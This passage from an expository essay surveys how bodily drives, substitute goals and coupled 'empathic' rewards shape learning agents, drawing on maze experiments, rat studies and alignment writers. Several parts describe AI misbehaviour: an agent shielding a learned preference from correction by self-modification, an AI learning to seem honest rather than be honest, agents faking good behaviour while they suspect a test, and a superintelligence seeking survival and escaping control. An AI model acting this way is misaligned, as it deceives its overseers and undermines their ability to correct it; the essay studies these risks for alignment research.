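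The best combination gave the adversary the exact maximum score for each level and let it make altered copies of difficult ones. It was highly robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 exposed the substitute, the lowest non-zero share tested. Designers rarely know the maximum score, so a more realistic adversary estimates it from the agent's best score so far in each level. In the third task, a version of the keys and chests game, this estimate was misleading because the agent rarely scored well by chance in the levels that exposed the substitute. Training with the adversary that altered levels then did worse than ordinary training. The methods also failed if no training level exposed the substitute, unless the adversary could create such a level itself.

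Regret matters here because choosing the worlds with the lowest scores doesn't work. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried that, most of the mazes the adversary collected in the cheese-in-the-corner task had cheese the mouse could not reach, and the mouse learned almost nothing. A designer who trained the creature in the worlds where it died soonest would probably end up with deserts without food. Regret in those deserts is zero, because no policy could do better.

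This kind of training needs a reward that remains correct in unusual worlds. Bodily drives provide one, because the drive-reduction reward depends only on the state of the body. If a program generates a world with blue fruit, the creature earns the right reward for eating it without anyone adding blue fruit to a list of foods. The disadvantage is that the best possible behaviour in a survival world is much harder to calculate than the shortest path to a piece of cheese.

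### Would sensing its own energy help?

Nobody seems to have tested whether an energy reading makes an agent more likely to learn the intended motive, so we can only infer an answer from the experiments above. There is some reason to think it would, because the reading means the same thing in every world and is a single number that rises after every useful meal. That makes it a simple feature with frequent feedback, the kind Langosco and colleagues expect a network to learn easily.

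The energy reading rises only after the creature has eaten, so to decide which way to walk, the creature needs something it can see from a distance. In the meadow, the colour and shape of the berries are enough. The creature uses the reading to decide when to look for food and the image to decide where to go. A creature trained there is therefore likely to learn to approach red round things when its energy is low, even if its energy reading is perfectly accurate.

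The form of the inputs may make the agent more likely to learn a substitute. In the dish task, the researchers gave the mouse six copies of the information about where the dish was and only one about where the cheese was. When they reduced the six to one, even ordinary training became fairly good at preventing the substitution, and when they added copies, it became much worse at this. In *EVAAA*, the agent gets a whole image alongside its few body readings. The network therefore gets much more information about how food looks than about what food does to the body, although an image is not the same as many copies of one fact. A designer could try giving the network several copies of the energy reading.

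An agent can also ignore clear evidence that it is making a mistake. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. It received its past rewards as an input. In training it sometimes had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent could have used its past rewards to detect the mistake, but the partner had never been wrong in training, so it had never needed to check. Similarly, a creature in a desert might gather red pebbles while its energy reading fell towards zero.

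If this is right, the energy reading lets the agent learn the intended motive, but the agent will learn it only if the training worlds require it. When food looks different in every world, the effect on energy is the only thing all foods have in common. An agent with a working memory could then learn to try things and return to whatever raised its energy. Yoshida's agent with three feeding places learned something like this about where food was, because the food kept moving during training. Varying what food looks like might work in the same way.

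The order of training might also matter. If Brown and Young's results apply here, a creature that first learned to eat red berries and later met red apples would mostly strengthen its preference for red and learn little about apples. Varying the food from the start would be safer than adding variety at the end, although it makes the early stages harder.

A creature that learned to eat anything nourishing might still be pursuing a high energy reading rather than energy itself, because the reading always matches its actual energy in training. An experimenter could test this by adding an object that temporarily raises the reading without supplying energy, and letting the creature experience what happens afterwards. If it kept returning to the object while real food was available, it would be pursuing the reading.

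### If the agent never stops learning

The agents described so far relied only on what they learned in training. Byrnes expects future brain-like AI to keep learning after release, and he argues that this makes its early surroundings much less important. Programmers can choose the "childhood environment" where an AI begins to learn, but it will eventually act in the real world, which they do not control. It will then settle into whatever ways of thinking and acting suit its reward function and that world. He compares this to parents who shape a child's behaviour at home, although very different behaviour may suit the child better after years in a distant city, whether or not the parents approve.

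He uses the same reasoning against the idea that raising an AI in a loving family could make it kind. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees this way from birth, and the animals have sometimes mauled people. Affection helps make a human child kind because the child has innate drives that respond to it. An AI would need similar drives in its reward function, as well as suitable experience.

By this argument, further learning in the desert should make the meadow creature's old substitute fade. Early goals persisted in Brown and Young's mazes after two-stage training in which the second stage contained only the new goal. The agent that still liked blue diamonds had not met one since the first stage, so it had no chance to learn that they were no longer rewarded. In their model, training with an unrewarded object in the maze can lower the value of that object's features. The desert would therefore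 correct the creature's taste for red only if it contained red things, and the creature would have to try yellow fruit to learn about it.

Byrnes calls his argument an oversimplified starting point. Adults who grew up in very different cultures have different ideas of a good life. They might all drift towards whatever suited their innate dispositions if they had unlimited time, but nobody does. He thinks early experience could matter for AI in particular because an AI may soon take irreversible actions.

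A small experiment by Shah and colleagues illustrates the problem. Their agent was rewarded for cutting down trees and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more of them were left, so the best policy was to cut fewer when they were scarce. At first the agent was so clumsy that getting better at cutting always increased its reward. It then became good enough to clear the whole forest in most of its 256 copies of the world, and got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually a few trees grew back, and it learned to leave them mostly alone when six or fewer remained. In other runs, trees could not grow back once they were all gone, and the agent still cut them all down. The reward function was correct throughout, but in those runs no trees were left by the time the agent could have learned to preserve them. A hungry creature that eats the last berry bush, or a poisonous red mushroom,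 would also learn too late to undo the harm.

Byrnes's other exception is self-modification. An AI can change its own code much more easily than a person can change their brain, so it could make a desire from its childhood permanent before experience could correct it. The meadow creature can't do this, because its actions affect only its body and the meadow. But Christov-Moore and colleagues want an agent's policy to be part of the world it acts in, so that the agent is truly vulnerable. If the agent's actions could change its policy, a capable agent with a taste for red things might be able to protect that taste from further learning.

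## What happens to the drives of animals and people when their surroundings change?

Biologists have studied what happens to animals' bodily drives when the body or the surroundings change. In one laboratory, rats responded sensibly to a need they had never felt before, but hungry seabirds swallow plastic. Some AI researchers also cite people's use of contraception, while others deny that we can learn anything about trained programs from that example.

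### A need the rats had never felt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied 12 rats that had never been short of salt. Whenever one metal lever slid out of the wall and a sound played, a tube then squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third lever was followed by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall.

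One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that make the body react as if it badly lacks sodium, and the next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, then sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any previous day, although strong salt had always disgusted them. Over 80% of them also made the mouth and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good. They treated the other two levers as before. After five days with free access to salt, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they had liked the strong solution when they last tasted it, later on the day of the test.

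Twelve rats is a small group, but nearly all of them changed. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005) found something similar with places instead of levers. Rats drank salt water in one compartment and plain water in another. When both compartments were empty, sodium-deprived rats preferred the one where they had drunk salt water, and normal rats preferred the other.

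Many learning algorithms store a single number for each cue, which records how good or bad its consequences have been. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, point out that such a number would have kept the rats away from the lever, because it changes only with new experience and all their experience had been bad. The rats must have remembered that the lever meant salt, and valued it afresh when they needed salt. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula:

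$$\tilde V(s_t) = (r_t + \log \kappa) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

$\tilde V$ is how attractive the cue is now, $r_t$ is the value the animal has learned for it, $\kappa$ represents the current state of the body and brain, and the last term is the discounted value of what comes next. In the state the rat was in when it learned about the cue, $\kappa$ is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the learned value is −2 and the shortage raises $\log \kappa$ to 4, the cue's value becomes +2, ignoring the last term. The formula describes this reversal but doesn't fully explain it, because nothing in it connects $\kappa$ with salt. A general rise in $\kappa$ would have made the sugar lever more attractive too. The rat's brain has to apply the change only to cues for salt, so it needs a record of which cues those are.

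### Why rats sometimes fail to make the connection

Rats do much worse when they have to plan a few steps ahead. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes compares the salt result with an experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. The thirsty rats tried the lever no more often than the chain, as if they didn't know sugar water is especially good when you are thirsty. Rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty pressed the lever much more.

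Byrnes thinks timing may explain the difference. In his account, innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive predictions of what is about to happen to the body, and respond to them according to its current needs. These predictions fade within seconds, or when other steps come before the outcome. The salt arrived the moment the lever retracted, whereas a rat that pressed for sugar water still had to walk to a container and open a flap. The same series of experiments supports this idea. Rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the food lever when they were full, but mostly didn't take the last step of opening the flap to get the food.

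This suggests a difference between rats and the frozen agents of earlier sections. If the meadow creature never ran short of water during training, a low water reading would be new to its network, and training would not have taught it to drink in response. Its drive could not correct this once its weights were frozen. The rats' innate circuits, however, were still working when the lever appeared, and could assign a value to the expected taste of salt even though the rats had never needed salt before.

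A designer could try to copy this arrangement by training one network to predict how each action changes the gauges, and having the program apply the drive function to those predictions whenever the creature had to choose. Even with its weights frozen, the creature could then start to seek something it had always avoided, as long as its predictions were still accurate. They might not be accurate in a desert full of unfamiliar fruit.

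The salt result may also be a special case. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* describes salt as the only food known to switch between punishing and rewarding an animal depending on the state of its body. The shortage was new to these rats, but wild animals often run short of sodium, so natural selection had plenty of time to produce a circuit for it in their ancestors.

### When the cue no longer means what it did

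When surroundings change too quickly for natural selection to keep up, a cue that served an animal's ancestors well can lead it to something useless or harmful. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with brown beer bottles, whose colour and dimpled glass resemble a female's back. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which used to be the sea but may now be a row of street lights. Some insects that breed in water lay their eggs on glass or asphalt, which reflects light much as a pond does. *Evolution of the polycrisis* also lists insects that gather at artificial lights and seabirds that can't tell the cues of plastic from those of plankton.

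A hungry seabird that eats plastic has a good drive to eat, but it eats the wrong thing. It resembles an agent that has learned a substitute goal, such as the creature that gathers red pebbles when its energy is low. The list of traps doesn't show how often this happens, because biologists who study traps look for failures. *Rapid environmental change in games* notes that some animals respond well when people suddenly change their surroundings.

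How long a trap lasts depends partly on where the animal's preference comes from. *Trapped by habitat choice* reports an evolutionary experiment comparing several ways of choosing a place to live. A trap can be very stable if animals inherit a fixed preference, but it is less stable if they prefer the kind of place they grew up in. Some of them will end up in the better habitat by mistake, and their offspring, who survive in greater numbers, will prefer it. Animals that choose a place by how well they do there should avoid the trap altogether, unless they misjudge how well they are doing. This gives some support to the hope that an agent guided by its own energy reading would cope better than one guided by the colour of food.

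Learning can also free an animal from a trap, and this may be necessary because natural selection often can't keep up with changes that people cause. But *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* notes that some traps give an animal only one chance in its life to respond. A hatchling that crawls onto a road, for example, won't get another chance to use what it learned.

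If individuals can't adapt by learning, the population has to change through deaths. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives the example of a lethal chemical that only animals with a certain mutation can break down. The survivors' descendants will be resistant, but the population first shrinks, perhaps severely. In the computer model in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015), traps did the most harm when they made up a large share of the available habitat, attracted animals strongly and greatly reduced their success.

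Over time, selection can change the senses that a drive relies on. According to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, many carnivores now have only broken copies of the genes for tasting sweetness, because they benefit little from detecting sugar.

### Contraception as a warning about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who expect advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, see people as a similar case. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines agents that care only about inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of their genes they pass on, directly or through relatives. Such agents would have no interest in sex with birth control, and would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. People are not like this, although natural selection has always favoured fitness in humans.

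Yudkowsky and Soares develop the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases them as claiming that knowing what process shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Someone who knew only that natural selection favours fitness would have struggled to predict that people would like ice cream, the sweetener sucralose or sex with contraception. The book argues that what a trained AI wants will be just as hard to predict.

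Soares writes in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people don't literally try to maximise their fitness, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He asks whether you would agree to die and be replaced by something that spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would find this a terrible offer. A commenter adds that evolutionary psychologists rejected the idea of people as fitness maximisers in the late 1980s.

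Soares also claims that the future would go badly if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that people care about fitness. People do care about their children, which seems fairly close to caring about fitness, but Soares argues that parents would still love children who gave up their genomes, so parents don't value the genes themselves. He thinks small differences like this grow as a mind gains more power to get what it wants.

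### Is evolution anything like training?

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, thinks the comparison fails because evolution and training work differently. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes evolution as two processes, one inside the other. Within a lifetime, a brain learns from rewards and from errors in its predictions. At a conservative two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. What it has learned is lost at death, except for what culture passes on, and natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes. Developers usually train an AI by adjusting one network directly, without an outer process like natural selection.

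Pope also denies that people today are like a trained agent in a new environment. Our ancestors learned in their world and we learned in ours, so he treats the two as separate training runs. A child who grows up with ice cream likes it because eating it was rewarding. If a program learned to like ice cream because its reward function rewarded eating it, nobody would call this a failure to generalise.

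This is a good objection to one use of the example. In CoinRun, the agent's learned motive no longer matched its reward function. A couple using contraception still finds sex rewarding, so their motive matches what their brains reward, but the rewarded behaviour no longer increases their fitness. Contraception is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent will learn the motive its drive was meant to teach. It is better evidence about the earlier step, in which designers choose a drive and hope that it will serve their purpose.

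The point about separate training runs is weaker on its own. Many of the first people to take the contraceptive pill were adults who had formed their motives before it existed. They encountered it much as a trained agent encounters a new environment, and they didn't start acting to maximise their descendants. Pope could answer that they were still learning and that their brains had never rewarded the number of descendants itself. That answer relies on the difference between reward and fitness, and would hold equally well if nobody had grown up with the pill.

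Pope goes further and argues that once we understand why evolution turned out as it did, and know that AI developers won't repeat the cause, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts about AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. The objection seems right where developers work a little like evolution. If they tried hundreds of reward functions, trained a new agent with each, and kept the function whose agent survived longest, they would be selecting a drive by its results, and agents trained with it might later satisfy that drive in an unwelcome way.

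Other critics would revise the comparison. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares training to selection by a breeder who has a particular trait in mind. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* argues that evolution never selected for fitness itself, and that the analogy, as far as it holds, suggests AIs will tend to do what their training selected them to do. Soares agrees that evolution cannot want anything but isn't reassured, because an AI might likewise regard people's wishes as too incoherent to count.

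### What genes can and cannot reward

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. Each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in a place the genes can't predict. Genes can attach reactions to signals from the senses, because those signals enter the brain at predictable places. Turner infers that human values come from fairly simple innate rewards and a lot of learning.

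Turner's evidence includes people blind from birth. Their brains develop a very different layout, so an innate circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it. Yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. Turner put the chance that genes directly access several such concepts at about 3%.

Commenters on the essay think genes can do more with simple signals than it suggests. One points out that bodies regulated themselves long before complex brains evolved, so genes could use interoception to define many goals, such as not being hungry, and leave the brain to learn what food is. Another cites imprinting, in which a crude innate detector picks out a parent at the right age and learning fills in the rest. Imprinting works well in nature, but a duckling can also imprint on a person.

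The salt experiment fits Turner's account with these additions. Genes could prepare the rats to value the taste of salt when their sodium was low, but the rats had to learn that the metal lever predicted that taste, because no gene could have prepared them for a lever.

But Turner's argument doesn't show that AI designers will do better than evolution. He starts from the problem of building an AI that values trees, where the designers can't know in advance how a network will represent a tree. Like evolution, the designers have to reward something they can detect.

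The designer of a simulated body can reward the true change in energy, whereas animals probably go by taste, as people's liking for sweeteners suggests. However, no simulator can measure whether a real person's life is going well. A designer who wants an AI to care about that has to reward something easier to measure, such as the person's approval, and then faces much the same problem as the genes, which probably reward taste rather than energy itself.

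## Can an agent's needs be made to include the needs of others?

A simulator that tracks one agent's hunger can track another's just as easily. Some researchers who hope to build AI that cares about people have therefore started with simulated agents that might care about each other.

### Sharing food through a fence

*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) bases its simplest simulated world on experiments in which two brown capuchin monkeys were separated by a mesh, and the only one that could reach the food shared it with the other. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has all the food, and the other, the Partner, can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10% chance of turning low at each step, and it then stays low until the agent gets food. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes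 food to the Partner. If either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row, the episode ends for both.

In the second world, the Partner is stuck at the left end of a row of five positions, and the food is at the right end. The Possessor has to fetch food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy is now a number with a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 per step, rises by 0.1 with each meal, and must stay between −1 and 1. A meal makes up for about 33 steps of energy loss, while a delivery and the walk back take about ten steps, so the Possessor can easily feed both agents.

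In the third world, both agents can walk around an open field, collect food, and feed themselves or each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move. At each step, each agent also has a 1-in-2,000 chance of an accident that immobilises it, and it then starves unless the other agent brings it food.

Yoshida and Man compared four kinds of agent. The first senses and regulates only its own energy. The second also receives its partner's energy as an input, which they call cognitive empathy. The third doesn't see its partner's energy, but the partner's drive counts as part of its own:

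$$D = D_{\text{self}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

The weight $w$ is 0.5. The link is a homeostatic coupling, which the paper calls affective empathy. The fourth kind of agent has both the coupling and the extra input.

The reward is the fall in $D$, so a coupled agent can earn reward by feeding its partner. In the second world, each agent's drive is its squared distance from the set point. Suppose the Possessor's energy is −0.2 and the Partner's is −0.6. If the Possessor eats a meal, its own drive falls from 0.04 to 0.01, and its reward is 0.03. If it gives the meal away, the Partner's drive falls from 0.36 to 0.25, and the Possessor's reward is half of that fall, or 0.055. Ignoring the walk, the Possessor earns more by giving a meal away when its partner is more than about twice as far below the set point as it is.

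The researchers trained each kind of agent 20 times in the two simpler worlds and mainly measured how long both agents stayed alive. The coupled agents learned to help. In the open field, for example, one agent fetched a food pellet for an immobilised partner, which could then move again. The agents without the coupling did not learn to help in any of the three worlds, even when they could see exactly how hungry their partner was.

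Yoshida and Man also counted how often the Possessor passed food when the Partner's energy was low. Coupled agents that couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it. Coupled agents that could see it were more selective. They needed the coupling to have a reason to help and the extra input to know when to do it, just as the meadow creature needs both a drive for energy and an energy reading.

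### Learning to read a partner's hunger

In these experiments, the simulator told the agents their partner's true energy, which no animal or robot could know. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man's 2025 follow-up, repeats the comparison with agents that have to work it out. Each agent now has an "emotional expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed, randomly generated network computes from its energy. The Possessor can see both its own expression and its own energy, so it can learn to infer one from the other. It trains a second network, the decoder, to minimise the average squared error

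$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\text{dec}_\theta(v_n) - s_n\big\|^2$$

where $v_n$ is its expression at one moment, $s_n$ is its energy at that moment, and $\theta$ stands for the decoder's weights. It then applies the decoder to its partner's expression, and the estimated energy takes the place of the true value in the coupling.

Coupled agents again learned to help. The table gives the average number of steps both agents survived in the second world. Where there are two numbers, they are for agents that received their partner's expression unchanged and agents that received it decoded.

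| Agent | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sees partner's state, no coupling | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Coupling only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

The uncoupled agents' results are about what one would expect if the Partner never got any food, since an agent that starts at its set point starves in 333 steps.

Coupled agents helped to some extent even when their decoder was random and untrained. Yoshida and Man suspect that this has to do with energy being a continuous number in this world, but they leave the question open. One possible explanation is that a random decoder will sometimes happen to estimate a larger drive when the partner is hungrier, so an agent with that decoder still gains by feeding its partner. This would also fit the large variation between runs with untrained decoders.

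The method works because both agents express hunger in exactly the same way. A robot that learned what distress looks like from its own overheating motors would have little basis for recognising it in a human face. The coupling also rewards the agent when its partner looks well fed, which in these worlds can only happen if the partner is well fed. In a more complex world, an agent might find it easier to change its partner's expression than to feed its partner.

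### Is shared vulnerability enough?

These results count against the simplest version of Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument that vulnerable agents who depend on each other will come to care. In the open field, each agent would sometimes need the other to survive, yet the uncoupled agents let each other starve.

However, the uncoupled agents had little reason to value their own survival. Under the drive-reduction reward, a Possessor near its set point loses nothing when the episode ends, like the well-fed creature at the edge of the cliff. The episode ends for both agents when either one starves, so a Possessor that wanted to stay alive should have fed its partner for selfish reasons.

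The agents also discounted future rewards too steeply to help a partner in return for help later. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counted for less than 1% of an immediate one, and an agent in the field had an accident on average only once every 2,000 steps.

A fairer test of Christov-Moore and colleagues' argument would give uncoupled agents a small reward for each step they stay alive, or reward them for empowerment, which drops to zero at death. They might then learn to feed their partners, because a partner's death ends the episode. The experimenter could then remove that rule. If the agents stopped helping, that would show they had helped only to keep themselves alive.

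The designers wrote the partner's need into the drive and chose its weight, so the coupling doesn't explain how care might arise from self-interest. It does show that a simple addition to the reward function can make an agent helpful in the world where it trains. Neither Yoshida and Man nor the follow-up reports moving trained agents to a new world or giving them an unfamiliar partner.

It is therefore unclear what motive the agents learned. In the second world the Partner never moves, so an agent that took every second meal to the left end would earn almost as much reward as one that kept the Partner's energy near its set point. The more selective agents probably did not follow such a simple routine, since they responded to their partner's state. One could test this by freezing the policy, then moving the Partner to the other end of the row or making it use energy faster. One could also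 add a third agent whose hunger had never counted in the reward. If the Possessor fed that agent too, the Possessor would have learned something broader than the drive required.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes discusses a more ambitious version of this idea, for brain-like AI at least as capable as a person. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he starts from the drives he thinks make people kind and considers which to copy.

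Byrnes calls the first one Sympathy Reward. A person finds it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. This is much like Yoshida and Man's coupling with a learned decoder, except that the reward depends on the person's thoughts, so the friend doesn't have to be present. The second is Approval Reward, which applies when the friend's feelings are about that person, who finds it pleasant to be admired and unpleasant to be blamed. Byrnes says that people also come to feel this reward when they only imagine what someone they admire would think of them, and that this produces pride and a moral self-image.

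In Byrnes's account, both rewards change sign when the other person is an enemy, so people enjoy the enemy's suffering and want to provoke them. Byrnes would leave spite and provocation out of an AI by making it treat everyone as a friend. He thinks it could still stand up to bullies, because it could sympathise with their victims and plan accordingly. But he also thinks people understand each other's emotions partly by briefly simulating them, so an AI that lacked an emotion might not understand people who had it. He considers including spite at a very low level, or only during training.

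Sympathy Reward would be dangerous on its own because a powerful AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would prevent this by making the AI take pride in being honest, following social norms and respecting what people want.

The first of three requirements for building these rewards is that the AI has concepts of human emotions that the reward function can find inside the network. Yoshida and Man's agents solved a simple version of this problem by learning from their own states, and Byrnes considers giving an AI human-like emotions so that it could do the same. He leans towards having the AI watch many videos of people and having programmers then look for the concepts it has formed.

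The AI must also use these concepts when it sees or thinks about a person. Byrnes would use detectors for things like human faces and speech, and give the AI some reward for paying attention to people.

Finally, those thoughts have to trigger the rewards. Videos might be enough for sympathy, but approval requires real people who can judge what the AI does. The programmers could choose whom the AI admires.

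### What could go wrong with social drives

Byrnes worries that the AI might draw the line between people and things in the wrong place. If it failed to recognise people as beings whose feelings matter, it could treat them the way people treat bacteria. If it included too many things, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. The detectors pick up faces and voices, which stand in for people much as red and round stand in for food in the meadow. Varying the training examples might help the AI recognise people correctly. But Byrnes points out that people also tend to avoid sympathising with others when it would be unpleasant, and an AI with a similar reward might learn to do the same.

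He is also unsure whether approval would restrain an AI far more powerful than the people around it. When he is tempted to lie, for example, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A sufficiently capable AI could tell lies that nobody would ever discover, so it might have no reason to be honest.

Against this, Byrnes notes that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people when he's sure he's right. He concludes that he mainly cares about being an honest person. People can even care how they would look to a cartoon character, and having more power over real people wouldn't change that. He thinks motives like this could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that an AI wouldn't develop them automatically.

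An AI rewarded for approval might learn to seem honest instead of being honest. Byrnes expects seeming honest to be easier to learn, because how the AI comes across immediately affects how people react. Agents in mazes learn the same kind of substitute, but here the people giving the reward might not notice. Byrnes therefore puts more hope in building an AI that dislikes being confused. He suspects that people with this dislike often come to admire clear thinkers and then take pride in being clear and truthful themselves, though he admits that he doesn't fully understand how this pride develops.

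The two rewards also have to be balanced, because sympathy has no effect if it is too weak and overwhelms everything else if it is too strong. Even an AI that wanted to respect social norms might gradually shift them until people accepted a life of drugged bliss. Byrnes replies that an AI that valued those norms should notice the shift and object to it, and that some range of strengths between the extremes should work. Nobody knows what that range is, and although Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 worked in their small worlds, they give no results for other values.

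Byrnes also worries about when to stop the learning. If people keep rewarding the AI for what looks good to them, it may reach situations where their judgement is wrong and learn the wrong lesson. If they stop, its existing reactions may no longer fit as the world and its own understanding change. Byrnes finds both options uncomfortable, but tentatively prefers to let the learning continue. His favourite plan is to build an AI that loves working out the truth and sharing it with people. He expects this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

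### A mother's instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made a similar proposal to a much larger audience in August 2025, suggesting that AI models be given "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025) reports in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models with 'maternal instincts'* that Hinton hopes these instincts would reduce the threat AI poses to humanity. Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain more control, and according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts to protect humanity*, he thinks trying to keep it permanently subservient won't work. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying, "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." A baby and its mother are the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

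The comparison with mothers and babies shows that an intelligent agent can be devoted to someone weaker, but not how to produce that devotion in a machine. Mothers have drives that evolved over millions of years and respond to particular signals, such as a baby's cry. They also routinely overrule their babies for the babies' own good, and most adults wouldn't want an AI to treat them that way. Byrnes doubts that love needs to be built into AI separately, because he thinks it works on much the same principles as sympathy and approval.

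Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of his own idea. LeCun wants to build AI that can act only to complete objectives people give it, within fixed guardrails. Two of the main guardrails would be submission to humans and empathy. He compares such guardrails to the instincts of animals.

LeCun and Hinton both want to build concern for people into AI from the start, but they disagree about whether people can control a superintelligent AI. Hinton thinks it will escape their control, so it has to want what is good for them. LeCun thinks the right design can keep it under control. His empathy guardrail would still need some measure of how people are doing, so his design also faces the problem of finding human emotions inside a network.

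### Raising an AI like a child

Like Byrnes, Yudkowsky thinks a loving family could not make an AI kind if the AI lacked a child's innate drives. He makes the case in *Detached Lever Fallacy*, named after a science fiction story he had heard about. In the story, a spaceship's crew captures an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain moves the lever that controls this ability to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality, the lever would be useless without the machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky compares a loving upbringing to the lever and the child's brain to the machinery.

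He adds that responding to surroundings takes more machinery than always behaving the same way. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather has to sense the cold and connect it to hair growth, which an animal that always has thick fur doesn't need to do. Similarly, it should be easier to make an AI that is kind to everyone than one that becomes kind only if people are kind to it, so a programmer who can't make the first kind of AI certainly can't make the second.

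Yudkowsky writes as if programmers would have to write each emotional response line by line. This doesn't describe modern AI very well, because a trained network can acquire responses that nobody wrote. But the main objection still holds, as Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents illustrate. These agents had full information about a suffering partner and a long time to learn from it, but nothing in their reward function depended on the partner's suffering.

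David Jilk and colleagues' 2017 version of the idea largely avoids this objection. They would first identify the basic drives that make people social, build those drives into an AI, and only then raise it in a caring family. Byrnes thinks this would probably work if anyone could complete the first step, but that it may be impractical. An AI that learned a thousand times faster than a person could gain twenty years of experience in about a week, so a developer who insisted on thousands of hours of conversation with a real family would quickly fall behind competitors who didn't. Byrnes would rather let the AI learn mostly from videos of people, which developers can speed up, with a smaller amount of live contact.

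### Growing up in a simulated society

Jacob Cannell, another researcher who expects advanced AI to resemble the brain, would replace the human family with a society of simulated agents. His plan, in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), starts with selfish agents that seek empowerment, which leads them to explore and acquire skills. To do well in a society, they have to predict what others will do, so they also learn what others want. The designers then connect this knowledge to the agents' own goals, so that by adulthood the agents are working for others.

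The connection is hard to make because, as Turner described, designers can't know in advance where a network will store what it learns about other agents' wishes. Cannell thinks evolution solved this with simple innate circuits that roughly detect what a learned circuit will later detect. When the two are active together often enough, they link up, as Cannell thinks happens in imprinting. AI designers could take a shortcut by training some agents first, finding the circuits that represent other agents' wishes, and using a trimmed copy of them to locate the corresponding circuits in later agents.

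Cannell would have these agents focus more on increasing others' empowerment than on satisfying their particular wishes, because people's wishes may change while the ability to pursue them stays useful. This might avoid the heroin problem, since a drugged person can do very little. But people may want to make a promise or settle down, which reduces their options, and an agent that cared only about empowerment would have no reason to help them do so.

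The agents would live in low-technology fantasy worlds where magic takes the place of science. In the final test, one agent gains great power and must choose either to bring all the others back to life and give them power, at the cost of its own life, or to rule forever at their expense. Human judges would score the agents' behaviour and could inspect their thoughts, but the agents would never learn their scores. The designers could also show the losing agents several winners' worlds and ask which one they would like to live in.

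This would be a much better test of care than a row of five positions, because it would show what an agent does once it no longer needs anyone. It would only work if the agents didn't know they were in a simulation, since a selfish agent that suspected a test could behave well until it was over. Cannell thinks the agents would have no way to find out, because they would have spent their whole lives in the simulated world and would have no concept of a computer.

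But an agent can suspect that someone is judging it without knowing about computers. Cannell points out that many human societies have believed in an afterlife that rewards good behaviour. If simulated agents came to believe this, their kindness would be hard to interpret. He considers this a bigger problem than agents discovering the simulation. He suggests designing their cultures so that the agents either don't believe in divine judgement or believe it depends on something unrelated to kindness.

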